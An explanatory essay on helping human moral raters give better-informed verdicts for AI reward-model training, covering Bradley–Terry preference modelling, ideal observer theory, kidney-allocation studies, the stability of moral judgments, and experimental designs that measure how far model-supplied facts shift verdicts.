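# Helping human moral raters with facts, arguments and time to reflect supplied by AI models

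## Moral raters and what it means to idealize them part-way

AI developers train and test their models partly on judgments about right and wrong made by people called raters. A rater reads a short case, or two answers a model has written, and decides which option is morally better. Raters often work quickly and know little about a case beyond what they see on the screen.

Partial idealization means trying to get better moral judgments from the same people by improving the conditions under which they judge. An AI model gives the rater facts about what each option would lead to, arguments, or a structured period of reflection, and the rater then judges the case again. The approach borrows from an old idea in moral philosophy, that the correct answer to a moral question is the one a fully informed, impartial and calm judge would give. No rater is such a judge, but a developer can give a rater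 some of that judge's advantages and see whether the rater's answer changes.

A verdict is a rater's judgment of one case. It is unaided if the rater gives it without help, and assisted if the rater gives it after receiving help. The supplying model is the model that provides the help, and it may or may not be the model in training.

### From verdict to reward

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) builds a research programme around choices such as which of two patients should get a kidney. An invented case in the same style is enough to follow a verdict through training. Patient A is 36, has two young children and has been on the waiting list for one year. Patient B is 59, has no dependents and has waited six years. The rater can give the kidney to A, give it to B or flip a coin. The description leaves out how likely the transplant is to succeed in each patient,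 how long each could live on dialysis, and what damaged their kidneys.

Suppose a developer puts this case to a chat model, which writes one answer recommending A and another recommending B, and the rater prefers the answer that recommends A. The developer stores the verdict as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$: the case, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The verdict is now a label. (This basic format has no slot for the coin flip, so a rater who sees nothing to choose between the patients must still pick one.)

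The labels then go to a reward model, a model that learns from them to give any answer a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual method, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer $i$ has a latent strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad p_i = e^{r_i},$$

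where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $r_i$ is the score. Training adjusts the scores to make the stored choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ across all the triples. The developer then trains another model to write answers that score highly.

What the raters know can change which option the fitted scores favour. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 in A's favour. If the same raters are told that A could live for years on dialysis and B could not, and they now split 40 to 60, the gap becomes $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, about −0.41, and training pushes the final model toward B. The formula does not distinguish the informed verdicts from the uninformed ones. Bradley–Terry treats each choice as a noisy reflection of the underlying strengths, so collecting more labels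 averages out random slips, but it does not remove an error that all the raters make in the same direction because they lack the same fact.

Researchers already apply this method to explicitly moral labels. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes it for self-driving cars. Annotators compare two driving sequences and pick the one whose actions are more ethically appropriate. A sequence's score is the sum of its steps' scores, and the loss is the same as above. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) compares a reward model trained on human moral labels with one trained on automatically generated labels, and uses each to train a further model. The reward model with automatic labels reached 71.3 to 75.4% accuracy on held-out cases from NormBank, a collection of human judgments about acceptable behaviour, close to the result with human labels. But accuracy here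 means agreement with verdicts that people gave earlier, so a reward model could score perfectly by reproducing hasty judgments.

A developer can check a label in a mathematics dataset against a proof or a calculation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with preference labels, which are judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. A labeler may also reward an answer for sounding confident when it is wrong. Without an independent check on a preference label, a developer can mainly examine how the rater reached it, and a quick verdict from someone who lacked the relevant facts gives the developer little reason to trust it.

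In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, rather than feeding them directly into a reward model. OpenAI notes that participants judged differences in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would need to give them more context and more time to deliberate.

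Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same study to ask why people preferred the answers they did. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add others. The researchers turned the criteria into scores and tested the scores on new answers. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues do not claim that any prompt has a single correct answer, and they warn that participants differed in effort and that the ready-made criteria may have anchored them. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants endorsed several criteria that call for data from real pilot schemes, so they evidently saw the question as partly factual.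 However, the procedure had no separate step in which they learned what the pilots had found before ranking the answers.

### The ideal observer, and how much of it a person can have

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern account of the perfect judge in 1952. On his analysis, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list his six conditions. The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", meaning able to visualize and use all of those facts at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and normal in every other respect. Firth limited the omniscience to non-ethical facts because an observer defined as knowing the moral truth could not be used to explain what moral truth is.

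Richard Brandt's 1959 version is slightly less idealized. In it, one thing is better than another if it would be preferred by anyone who was fully informed about both, imagined them vividly, and was impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth was analysing what moral words mean, whereas Brandt mainly wanted a standard for when a moral judgment is correct. Brandt's purpose is the relevant one for someone deciding which of many verdicts to trust.

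Firth conceded that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Critics objected that if no one fits this description, it is hard to see how anyone could find out what the observer would say, or why they should care. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people construct from everyday experience. They notice that the bystanders who judge them are often misinformed or have something at stake, and they learn to imagine one who is well informed and has nothing at stake. Philosophers still dispute whether idealized responses have any authority over actual ones, but Smith's account at least treats the conditions as a matter of degree, so an experimenter can try to meet them in part.

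| Condition | What a rater can have in part | What no rater can have |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The main facts about this case, such as each patient's prognosis | Every non-ethical fact |
| Imaginative | A concrete account of what each outcome would be like for the people in it | All the facts vividly in mind at once |
| Impartial | No stake in the outcome; a description without race, religion or wealth | Freedom from every bias, including bias that enters through correlated facts |
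| Calm | Time, rest and no deadline | Judgment without any passion |
| Consistent | The same case again in another order or wording, next to the earlier verdict | The same verdict on every like case, on every day |

Information looks like the easiest of these to supply, but it is also where the part-way version departs most from the original. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, so nobody has to decide which facts are relevant. Giubilini and Savulescu note that a test of moral relevance would have begged the question Firth was trying to answer. A rater can take in perhaps a dozen facts, so somebody has to choose them, and in partial idealization the model that supplies the facts makes much of that choice.

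In partial idealization, a real person gives a second verdict under conditions that are better but still far from ideal. This differs from asking a model to simulate an ideal judge, where the result is the model's prediction of a verdict that nobody has given.

### Errors that people recognize as errors

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe the same problem in hospital practice. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at three in the morning with the news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, he had no time to look at the charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

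Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg group the main sources of error in a moral judgment as ignorance, confusion and bias, alongside related problems such as forgetfulness, inattention and strong emotion. They argue for correcting these errors on the grounds that people already object to them. Most of us dismiss an opponent's moral opinion when we think it rests on ignorance or prejudice, even if we are slower to apply the test to ourselves. Correcting for these errors therefore holds people to their own standard rather than an outside one.

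Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that they would find it unacceptable if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite this "Marshall hypothesis" as a precedent and consider it confirmed by a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar. They conclude more generally that research can estimate what people would think under better conditions as well as what they think now.

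Kidney allocation is their test case. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a transplant when the researchers wrote, and someone often has to choose between two of them. The researchers first survey people about which features of a patient should and should not influence the choice. They then edit the answers for clarity, add features that ethicists have proposed and respondents may have overlooked, and ask new respondents about the edited list. In preliminary results, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should play no part. Almost everyone accepted urgency of need, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success. Dependents, mental health and criminal records were controversial, so raters can be expected to disagree about Patient A's two children.

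In the next stage, participants choose between two patients when some features favour one and the rest favour the other, because people are better at saying which features matter than how much weight each should get. They can flip a coin if they see no significant difference between the patients, and these coin flips show which differences they regard as significant. Machine learning then fits a model to each person's choices. Because the model uses features that people named, it can often show why a person chose as they did.

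So far this predicts the verdicts people actually give, including their mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose estimating the effect of ignorance by giving participants no, some, moderate or much information and recording how their choices change. They would look for confusion by having the patients differ on three, six or nine features. A participant who gives a feature great weight when there are nine features but little when there are three may be confused by the number of details, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable sensitivity to context. They would test for bias by hiding the features that people say should not count and checking whether, for example, Black and white patients who are otherwise alike are still treated differently, since a postal code can stand in for race.

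The end product is an AI that predicts what the surgeon would say if free of ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon still decides, but a disagreement with the prediction is a reason to reconsider. For training AI models, the information experiment is arguably more useful than the finished predictor, because in it an actual person judges the same sort of case with more information. The experiment also includes a test for whether a verdict that changes with new information has improved. If the information is relevant and the participant sees it as relevant, the more informed verdict is better, or at least closer to what that person really values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tried all of these manipulations when they wrote the paper, and they call them "rough experimental suggestions".

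### Starting from the user's principles

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg infer what a person cares about from hundreds of choices, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor takes the person's principles as input. The advisor is software that they describe but have not built. For example, a user who cares about animal welfare would tell it so and ask for a restaurant. The software would gather the facts, which the user doesn't have the time or patience to collect, and recommend the restaurant that best fits the user's principles. Its advice is always about what the user ought to do given those principles. It therefore lacks the absoluteness of Firth's observer, whose reactions do not vary with the principles of whoever is asking. Giubilini and Savulescu regard this as an advantage because it respects the user's autonomy.

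For users who cannot state their principles, the software would ask about particular situations and infer rules from their answers. When its advice seems wrong, the user has something specific to disagree with. Someone who chooses strict utilitarianism and is told that they should give away half their income may decide to give a third instead, or may decide that they were never a utilitarian.

In the kidney case, a rater may sincerely hold that urgency, waiting time and family responsibilities all matter, but those principles do not choose between A and B until somebody supplies the weights. The advisor also gives a recommendation as well as facts, and a rater who follows it may be reporting the software's calculation rather than their own judgment. The user's principles are not the only input either, because Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts install filters, for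 instance against advice to kill or steal. They also hope that the advisor might ideally become "perhaps even persuader" as well as adviser. That may be a reasonable ambition for a personal assistant, but it is awkward for a tool whose output would be recorded as what the rater thinks.

There is some evidence that people want their better-informed judgments to count. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI should be able to reason as its users do, surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight for unusually short or long completion times. Participants rated how desirable various qualities would be in an AI making life-and-death decisions about kidney allocation and unavoidable car accidents. Over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide "similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information", and another quarter rated this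 very desirable. Most considered accuracy essential, and more than half gave correcting systematic errors and biases one of the top two ratings.

I'd be cautious with this result for several reasons, and the sample is only one of them.

The sample is small and entirely American. Before giving ratings, participants read a description of a human-like AI that reasons as "a thoughtful, informed person" would, alongside an alternative whose reasoning can feel "foreign", and that wording may have swayed them. Sinnott-Armstrong is also among the paper's authors, so the survey is not independent support for his earlier proposal. The preference also has limits. When Keswani and colleagues compared high-stakes with low-stakes uses, the importance of an AI deciding as its user would decide was 0.37 points higher for high-stakes uses on a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest increase among the five qualities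 they tested. Most importantly, participants said what they would want from an AI, but none of them judged a case and then judged it again after receiving more time and information.

Suppose the kidney rater picks A after reading the short description. The supplying model then adds that A is stable on dialysis and that B will probably die within a year without the transplant, and the rater switches to B. If the rater agrees that the prognosis matters, the switch meets Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's test. But the rater may have switched because the information about B came last, or because the model seemed to favour B, and another model might have emphasized A's children instead. The stored label would be the same whatever the reason for the switch, so it doesn't show whether the changed verdict is better or only different.

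## Measuring how far a rater's verdict moves

The rater in the kidney case who switched to Patient B after reading about dialysis might have switched anyway. When researchers ask people the same moral question twice, a few days apart, a fair number of answers change even though nothing relevant has happened in between. To measure the effect of the help, an experimenter has to estimate how far the verdicts would have moved without it.

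One design for measuring how far a rater's verdict moves has five steps. Raters first judge a case unaided and say how confident they are. The experimenter then assigns them at random to groups, at least one of which gets no help. The other groups receive the assistance. Everyone then judges the case again, and a third time a week or more later.

### The unaided verdict

An experimenter could skip the first verdict, show the facts to a random half of the raters, and compare the two halves' answers. This between-person design gives a fair estimate of the average effect, but it can't show whose verdicts the facts changed. If 70% of the uninformed raters choose the younger patient and only 40% of the informed raters do, the facts may have moved 30 in every 100 raters to the older patient, or they may have moved 60 to the older patient and 30 to the younger one.

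In a within-person design, each rater judges before and after the intervention, so the experimenter can count how many verdicts change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-person comparisons alone cannot accurately estimate how far wording moves people's moral judgments. All earlier experiments on the subject had used such comparisons, so they ran a within-person study of four framing effects. The five-step design combines the two methods by recording a baseline for each rater and comparing randomly assigned groups.

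Confidence matters because a choice alone does not show whether a rater holds a firm view or is nearly undecided. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) used a seven-point scale and found answers one point from the middle hard to interpret, since they might express a weak opinion or none. They suggest that future studies use a two-way choice and a separate confidence rating.

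The question also has to be asked in the same way before and after the help. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two actions is morally better can reverse depending on how a researcher asks for it. A developer who asks raters for a choice before the help and a score after it could therefore record a shift that the help did not cause.

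Wording has a smaller but measurable effect. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on describing the same options in positive or negative terms. The groups differed on average by half a standard deviation, or by 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The order of cases also matters, and expertise doesn't seem to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found professional philosophers no less susceptible than other people to order effects on familiar dilemmas. Experimenters usually randomize the order, which spreads its influence evenly across the groups without removing it.

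### How often people depart from their own answers

The most detailed evidence on how verdicts change without help comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants answered questions about kidney allocation in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they compared 60 pairs of fictional patients. Six of these comparisons appeared in every session. The researchers expected three of the six to be easy and expected people to disagree on the other three.

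The researchers swapped the patients left and right and shuffled the list of features so participants would be less likely to recognize a comparison. They excluded any session in which a participant gave the kidney to someone described as losing years of life from the transplant. In the second of two studies, participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental choices probably explain little.

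Boerstler and colleagues define a participant's stability on a comparison as the share of answers that match the participant's more frequent choice, so it can range from 50% to 100%. Stability averaged about 99% or more on the easy comparisons. It averaged 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three controversial comparisons in the second study, and 89.7% on the only comparison in the first study that really divided people. On these four comparisons, 10 to 14% of answers departed from the participant's usual choice. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%.) Only 5 of the 52 participants analysed in the second study were perfectly stable on all six comparisons.

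A before-and-after experiment would show more switching than these percentages suggest. Someone who chooses the same patient nine times out of ten has a stability of 90%. Those ten answers make 45 possible pairs, and the two answers disagree in 9 of them, or 20%. The average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report for the 86.4% comparison imply that two answers from the same person differed about one time in five.

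To look for causes, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. People departed from their usual choice more often when the two patients' scores were close (on the controversial comparisons, the rank correlation between the gap and stability was 0.54). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since participants on the 86.4% comparison took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). The number of features on which the patients differed also explained little, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on five features, as many as in the controversial ones.

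Raters change their verdicts without help most often on close calls, which are also the cases where a developer would most want to help them.

Both studies were small, with 19 of 30 participants included in the analysis in the first and 52 of 82 in the second. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by much the same team, analysed 404 people over three to five sessions. It found that 6 to 20% of answers differed from a person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. Close calls again predicted unstable answers, as did relying on many features and, more weakly, taking longer to answer.

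Verdicts on dilemmas that don't involve kidneys are unstable too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of the answers switched between "should" and "should not". Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote all three of these studies, so they are less independent than they look. But Helzer and colleagues had earlier found the same correlation of 0.66 between first and second ratings.

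### Random assignment and the control group

The experimenter measures this movement with a control group, whose members give both verdicts at the same interval as everyone else but receive no help in between. Because the experimenter assigns raters at random, the control group's change is a fair estimate of how much the helped raters would have changed without help.

Raters' verdicts can change without any help for several reasons. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which simulates moral surveys, distinguishes random answers on close calls, fluctuations in the weight a rater gives each consideration, and real changes of view. Subtracting the control group's average change from the aided group's removes the effect of all three, though it doesn't show which of them occurred.

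Without a control group, regression to the mean is easy to mistake for an effect. A very high or low first answer usually owes something to chance, and the chance part is unlikely to repeat. If first and second ratings have the same average $\mu$ and the same spread, and their correlation is $\rho$, a linear prediction of the second rating is

$$E[y_2 \mid y_1] = \mu + \rho\,(y_1 - \mu).$$

With the correlation of 0.66 and a mean of 4 on a seven-point scale, raters who first answer 7 will answer about 6 on average the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them.

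Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, produced an apparent case of social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, the researchers told them that the average rating from 200 other students was on the screen but invisible. A computer had actually set this "group rating" equal to the student's own or up to three points above or below it. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, the usual analysis indicated that they had moved toward the ratings they had never seen.

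A high first rating leaves little room above it on an eight-point scale, so the computer more often paired it with a lower group rating. High ratings also tend to fall when people are asked again, regardless of the group rating, which can look like movement toward the group. Once Yu and Chen added the first rating to the analysis, the apparent influence fell from 0.082 points per point of disagreement to 0.005.

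A developer can make the same mistake by offering help only to raters who disagreed with the majority. Some of them gave an answer that was unusual even for them and would have returned to their normal view without help, but the developer would credit the help for the change. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes the same problem in health programmes that have no equivalent comparison group. Random assignment avoids it as long as the developer compares the change among helped raters who began in the minority with the change among control raters who also began in the minority.

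Asking people about their behavior may itself change it. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, note that drinkers in the control groups of alcohol trials commonly cut down, which suggests that questions about drinking can reduce it. They tested whether regression to the mean explains part of the fall. A moral question might similarly prompt a rater to think, and the change in a control group that receives no help includes that effect along with the others.

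### Pleasing the experimenter and looking consistent

An unhelped control group does not address demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see and supply it. A rater who answers a question, reads a page of new material and then sees the same question again can easily conclude that the material was supposed to make a difference, while a control rater, who reads no such page, doesn't get that cue. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong worried about demand effects even though their experiment offered no help, so they changed the characters' names between sessions to make participants less likely to notice the repetition.

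The wish to appear consistent has the opposite effect. Raters who have just chosen the younger patient may stand by that choice because reversing it would look careless. The measured effect of the facts is then smaller than it would have been for someone who hadn't already given an answer.

Two additions improve this design. The experimenter can give the control group an irrelevant text of the same length and appearance, such as a history of dialysis machines. This gives the control raters a similar cue that something should change, though it may be weaker than the cue from a text that plainly favours a patient. The experimenter can also add groups that skip the first verdict, some with help and some without. If help makes a larger difference among these raters, committing to a first verdict probably held the others back. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design. It needs more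 raters, which is presumably why it is uncommon.

### The delayed repeat

A second verdict given a minute after the help may reflect only what the rater read last. The third verdict tests whether the change lasts after that impression fades.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected that a change of mind based on reasons would last, and they used a third session to check. Among the 241 people they analysed, answers that had reversed between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing between the second and third as answers that had not. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. So most switching without help looks like wavering. If help gives raters reasons they accept, their changes should be more likely to last than those in the control group.

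Lasting change is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some raters will remember their second answer and repeat it. Judgments also drift for reasons unrelated to help. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that the participants with the steadiest answers relied more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them as the sessions went on. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether these people were tired or had worked out what they thought. The control group therefore also needs to repeat its judgments after the delay.

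People also drop out. The same study began with 1,410 participants, but only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions. If the help makes some raters more likely to return than others, the randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable by the third verdict.

### Net change and the number who switch

Net change is the number of raters who switch toward an option minus the number who switch away from it. It determines how the overall split moves, but it can be small even when many raters switch. In the controversial comparison with 86.4% stability, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time overall. If about one in five of them gave a different answer when asked again, as estimated above, then out of 100 raters, ten could switch in each direction, for a net change of zero.

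An experimenter should report how many raters switch in each direction as well as the net change. Help that moves 30 raters toward the older patient and nobody away has the same net effect as help that moves 45 toward and 15 away, but twice as many raters switch in the second case. If the experiment has no control group, some of those 60 switches may have nothing to do with the help.

The shift is the change in the helped raters' verdicts minus the change in the control group's. It estimates the effect of the help on the group as a whole, but nobody can tell from it whether a particular rater switched because of the help or would have switched anyway.

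### Swapping the supplying model

The design so far estimates how one model's help changes verdicts. To learn how much of the effect depends on that model, the experimenter adds a group that gets the same kind of help from a different model. The experimenter assigns raters to the models at random and keeps the cases, instructions, length and layout the same.

Call the supplying models A and B, and measure change in percentage points toward the older patient. Write $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the changes in the groups with help and $\Delta_0$ for the change in the control group. The corrected shifts are

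$$s_A = \Delta_A - \Delta_0, \qquad s_B = \Delta_B - \Delta_0.$$

The shared shift is half their sum and the model-specific shift is half their difference:

$$S = \frac{s_A + s_B}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{s_A - s_B}{2}.$$

Each model's effect is therefore the shared part plus or minus the specific part, $s_A = S + D$ and $s_B = S - D$. The control group's change cancels out of $D$, which equals $(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)/2$, so an experimenter without a control group can still estimate how much the choice of model matters, but not the shared shift $S$.

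The following numbers are invented. Each group has 100 raters.

| Group | Switch toward the older patient | Switch away | Net change | Corrected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11 | 9 | +2 | |
| Model A | 28 | 8 | +20 | +18 |
| Model B | 9 | 19 | −10 | −12 |

The shared shift is $(18 - 12)/2 = +3$ points and the model-specific shift is $(18 + 12)/2 = 15$ points. So 15 of the 18 points by which model A moved raters toward the older patient depend on which model supplied the information. A developer who had tested only model A would have reported all 18 points as the effect of information.

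If a share $u$ of $n$ raters switches toward the older patient and a share $v$ switches away, the standard error of the net change is $\sqrt{(u + v - (u-v)^2)/n}$. For the invented counts, this gives a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +15 points for the shared shift and 7 to 23 for the model-specific shift. These 300 raters are enough to detect that the models shift verdicts differently, but too few to tell whether the help has any common effect. Heavy switching widens both intervals, so experiments on close calls need more raters.

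The experimenter should work out the split for each case before averaging. Otherwise, a model that favours the older patient in one case and the younger in the next could appear to have no effect. The model-specific shift covers everything that differs between the two models' help, including accuracy, tone and choice of facts, so the experimenter can't tell from a large value which of these mattered. Raters who go along with whatever a text seems to favour will increase this shift whenever the two texts favour different patients.

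The shared shift can include the effect of a leaning that both models have, so it is not a measure of neutral information either. Two models trained on similar text may both emphasize years of life gained and neglect time on the waiting list, and the shift this causes will count as shared. Replacing model B with a model that lacks the leaning could change the result. Whether agreement between models is any evidence that they are right is a separate question.

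We also can't tell from the size of a shift which verdict is correct. If both models gave raters the same false survival rate, the shared shift could be large and last for weeks. An accurate figure might change almost no one's verdict, because most raters had already guessed it.

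## Giving raters facts about consequences

A rater's verdict depends partly on beliefs about what each option will lead to, which can be true or false, and partly on how much the rater cares about each outcome. A model that supplies only facts should change just the beliefs. For example, an accurate survival figure should change the verdict only if it differs from what the rater had assumed and concerns an outcome the rater cares about.

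In symbols, let $b_{ok}$ be the amount of outcome $k$ that the rater expects from option $o$, and let $w_k$ be the weight the rater gives that outcome. The option's overall appeal is

$$V_o = c_o + \sum_k w_k\, b_{ok},$$

where $c_o$ stands for anything that matters to the rater apart from consequences, such as the view that six years on a waiting list give a patient a claim to the next kidney. The rater picks the option with the higher $V_o$. If new facts change the expectations from $b$ to $b'$, the case for Patient B over Patient A changes by

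$$\sum_k w_k\big[(b'_{Bk}-b'_{Ak})-(b_{Bk}-b_{Ak})\big].$$

The term $c_o$ drops out, so a rater who decides purely by waiting time has no reason to react to a prognosis.

### Two raters and one set of figures

Suppose the supplying model gives two raters, Nadia and Owen, the following figures for the kidney case. The figures are invented.

| | Patient A, aged 36 | Patient B, aged 59 |
|---|---|---|
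| Chance of surviving five years on dialysis | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of surviving five years with the transplant | 95% | 80% |
| Average further years of life on dialysis | 15 | 3 |
| Average further years of life with the transplant | 33 | 14 |

Nadia wants to give the kidney to the patient whose chance of surviving the next five years it would raise most. Before she saw the table, she assumed that each patient had a 50% chance on dialysis and that a transplant would raise A's chance to 95% and B's to 75%. She chose A because the gain would be 45 percentage points for A and only 25 for B. The table shows a gain of 15 points for A and 60 for B, so she switches to B. Her values haven't changed, but she was wrong about which patient would gain more from the kidney.

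Owen wants the kidney to add as many years of life as possible. He had guessed that A would gain 25 years and B 10. The table shows gains of 18 and 11, so A's lead falls from 15 years to 7, and Owen still chooses A. He has understood the figures as well as Nadia has, and he is right to keep his verdict given what he cares about. A developer who judged the quality of the facts by how many verdicts they changed would wrongly count Owen as a failure.

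An experimenter can check whether the facts worked this way by asking raters for their beliefs as well as their verdicts, before and after the help. If Nadia's estimate of B's chances on dialysis drops and her verdict changes with it, the facts probably worked as intended. If her verdict changes but her estimates don't, something else influenced her, perhaps the tone of the text.

Beliefs and weights are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Few raters make these calculations explicitly, and someone who reads what a week of dialysis involves may discover that they care more about quality of life than they had realized. Their weights have then changed, though many people would welcome that change.

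### Moral cases with more and less information

In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few experiments that vary how much people know about a moral case. They gave 334 first-year psychology students in Montpellier three dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Half of the students, chosen at random, read a short scenario before each dilemma, and the other half saw only the questions. Everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 6, how appropriate the killing would be and then whether they would do it.

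The scenario had no detectable effect on ratings of appropriateness, but it raised willingness to act by 0.50 points. Students who read it also found it more plausible that the killing would save the five and that nothing better was available (3.31 against 3.03 on a six-point scale). This is what one would expect if the information worked by changing beliefs, but the increase in plausibility accounted for only 0.08 points of the effect on willingness to act.

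The result is awkward for a developer because the scenario had no effect on students' answers about what was right, which is usually what a developer wants to know from raters. The test was also weak, because the bare question about the footbridge dilemma already told students that pushing the stranger would stop the trolley and save five workmen. The scenario added little beyond the assurance that there was no other way. The study also compared different students, so it can't show how many people changed their answers.

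Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, used a procedure closer to what a developer would want. They mainly test whether models treat people fairly when a demographic label is hidden in a logic puzzle, but to prepare the test they had people judge 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a close friend and fellow teacher bullying students. Annotators read the dilemma and chose whether the teacher should stay silent or report the friend, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the school dismisses the teacher for negligence. If the teacher reports the friend, the friendship ends. The majority favoured reporting both times.

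This is a very small exercise, with three annotators and no control group that answered twice without reading the consequences. Agreement among the annotators was 0.32 before they read the consequences and 0.36 after, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shafiei and colleagues do not report how often annotators changed their choices, and the difference in agreement could have come from a few changes or many.

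The annotators also said which option was better for a particular person in the dilemma, and their agreement on this was 0.92. They mostly agreed about who would benefit but still disagreed about what to do, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from how they weighed the facts. More facts of the same kind would be unlikely to remove it.

### Whether changed beliefs last

There is much better evidence on whether facts supplied by a model can change beliefs, though it concerns conspiracy theories rather than the consequences of moral choices. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes.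 A randomly assigned control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average among people who discussed it, and by 1 to 3% in the control group. The researchers followed up with participants from the first of their two main studies after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. The design therefore includes most of the steps needed to measure a moral shift.

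In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper's data, summarized in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190, and again reported a fall of about 20% that persisted. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

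Later work mostly suggests that the facts cause the change in belief. *Just the facts*, a follow-up, varied the instructions to the model, and the effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that beliefs also fell when participants thought the model was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI. So deference to a machine is probably not the main explanation, although in the original study people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more.

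It also seems to help to give people facts that address their own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 people in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Those who discussed their theory with a model ended up with belief 0.38 standard deviations lower than control participants, who either had an unrelated chat or read a fixed fact sheet about the shooting.

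Moral rating differs from the conspiracy study in two ways. First, the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo which way to persuade people, which was defensible because the claims were unsubstantiated, but nobody can say in advance which way to persuade raters about Patients A and B. Second, a conspiracy belief is almost entirely about what is true, whereas a moral verdict also depends on how much weight the rater gives each consideration. PsyPost reports that in a meta-analysis of data from 28,000 people, corrections had larger effects when they addressed the exact belief being measured. A fact about dialysis directly addresses Nadia's estimate but affects her verdict only through that estimate, so we should expect verdicts to move less than beliefs.

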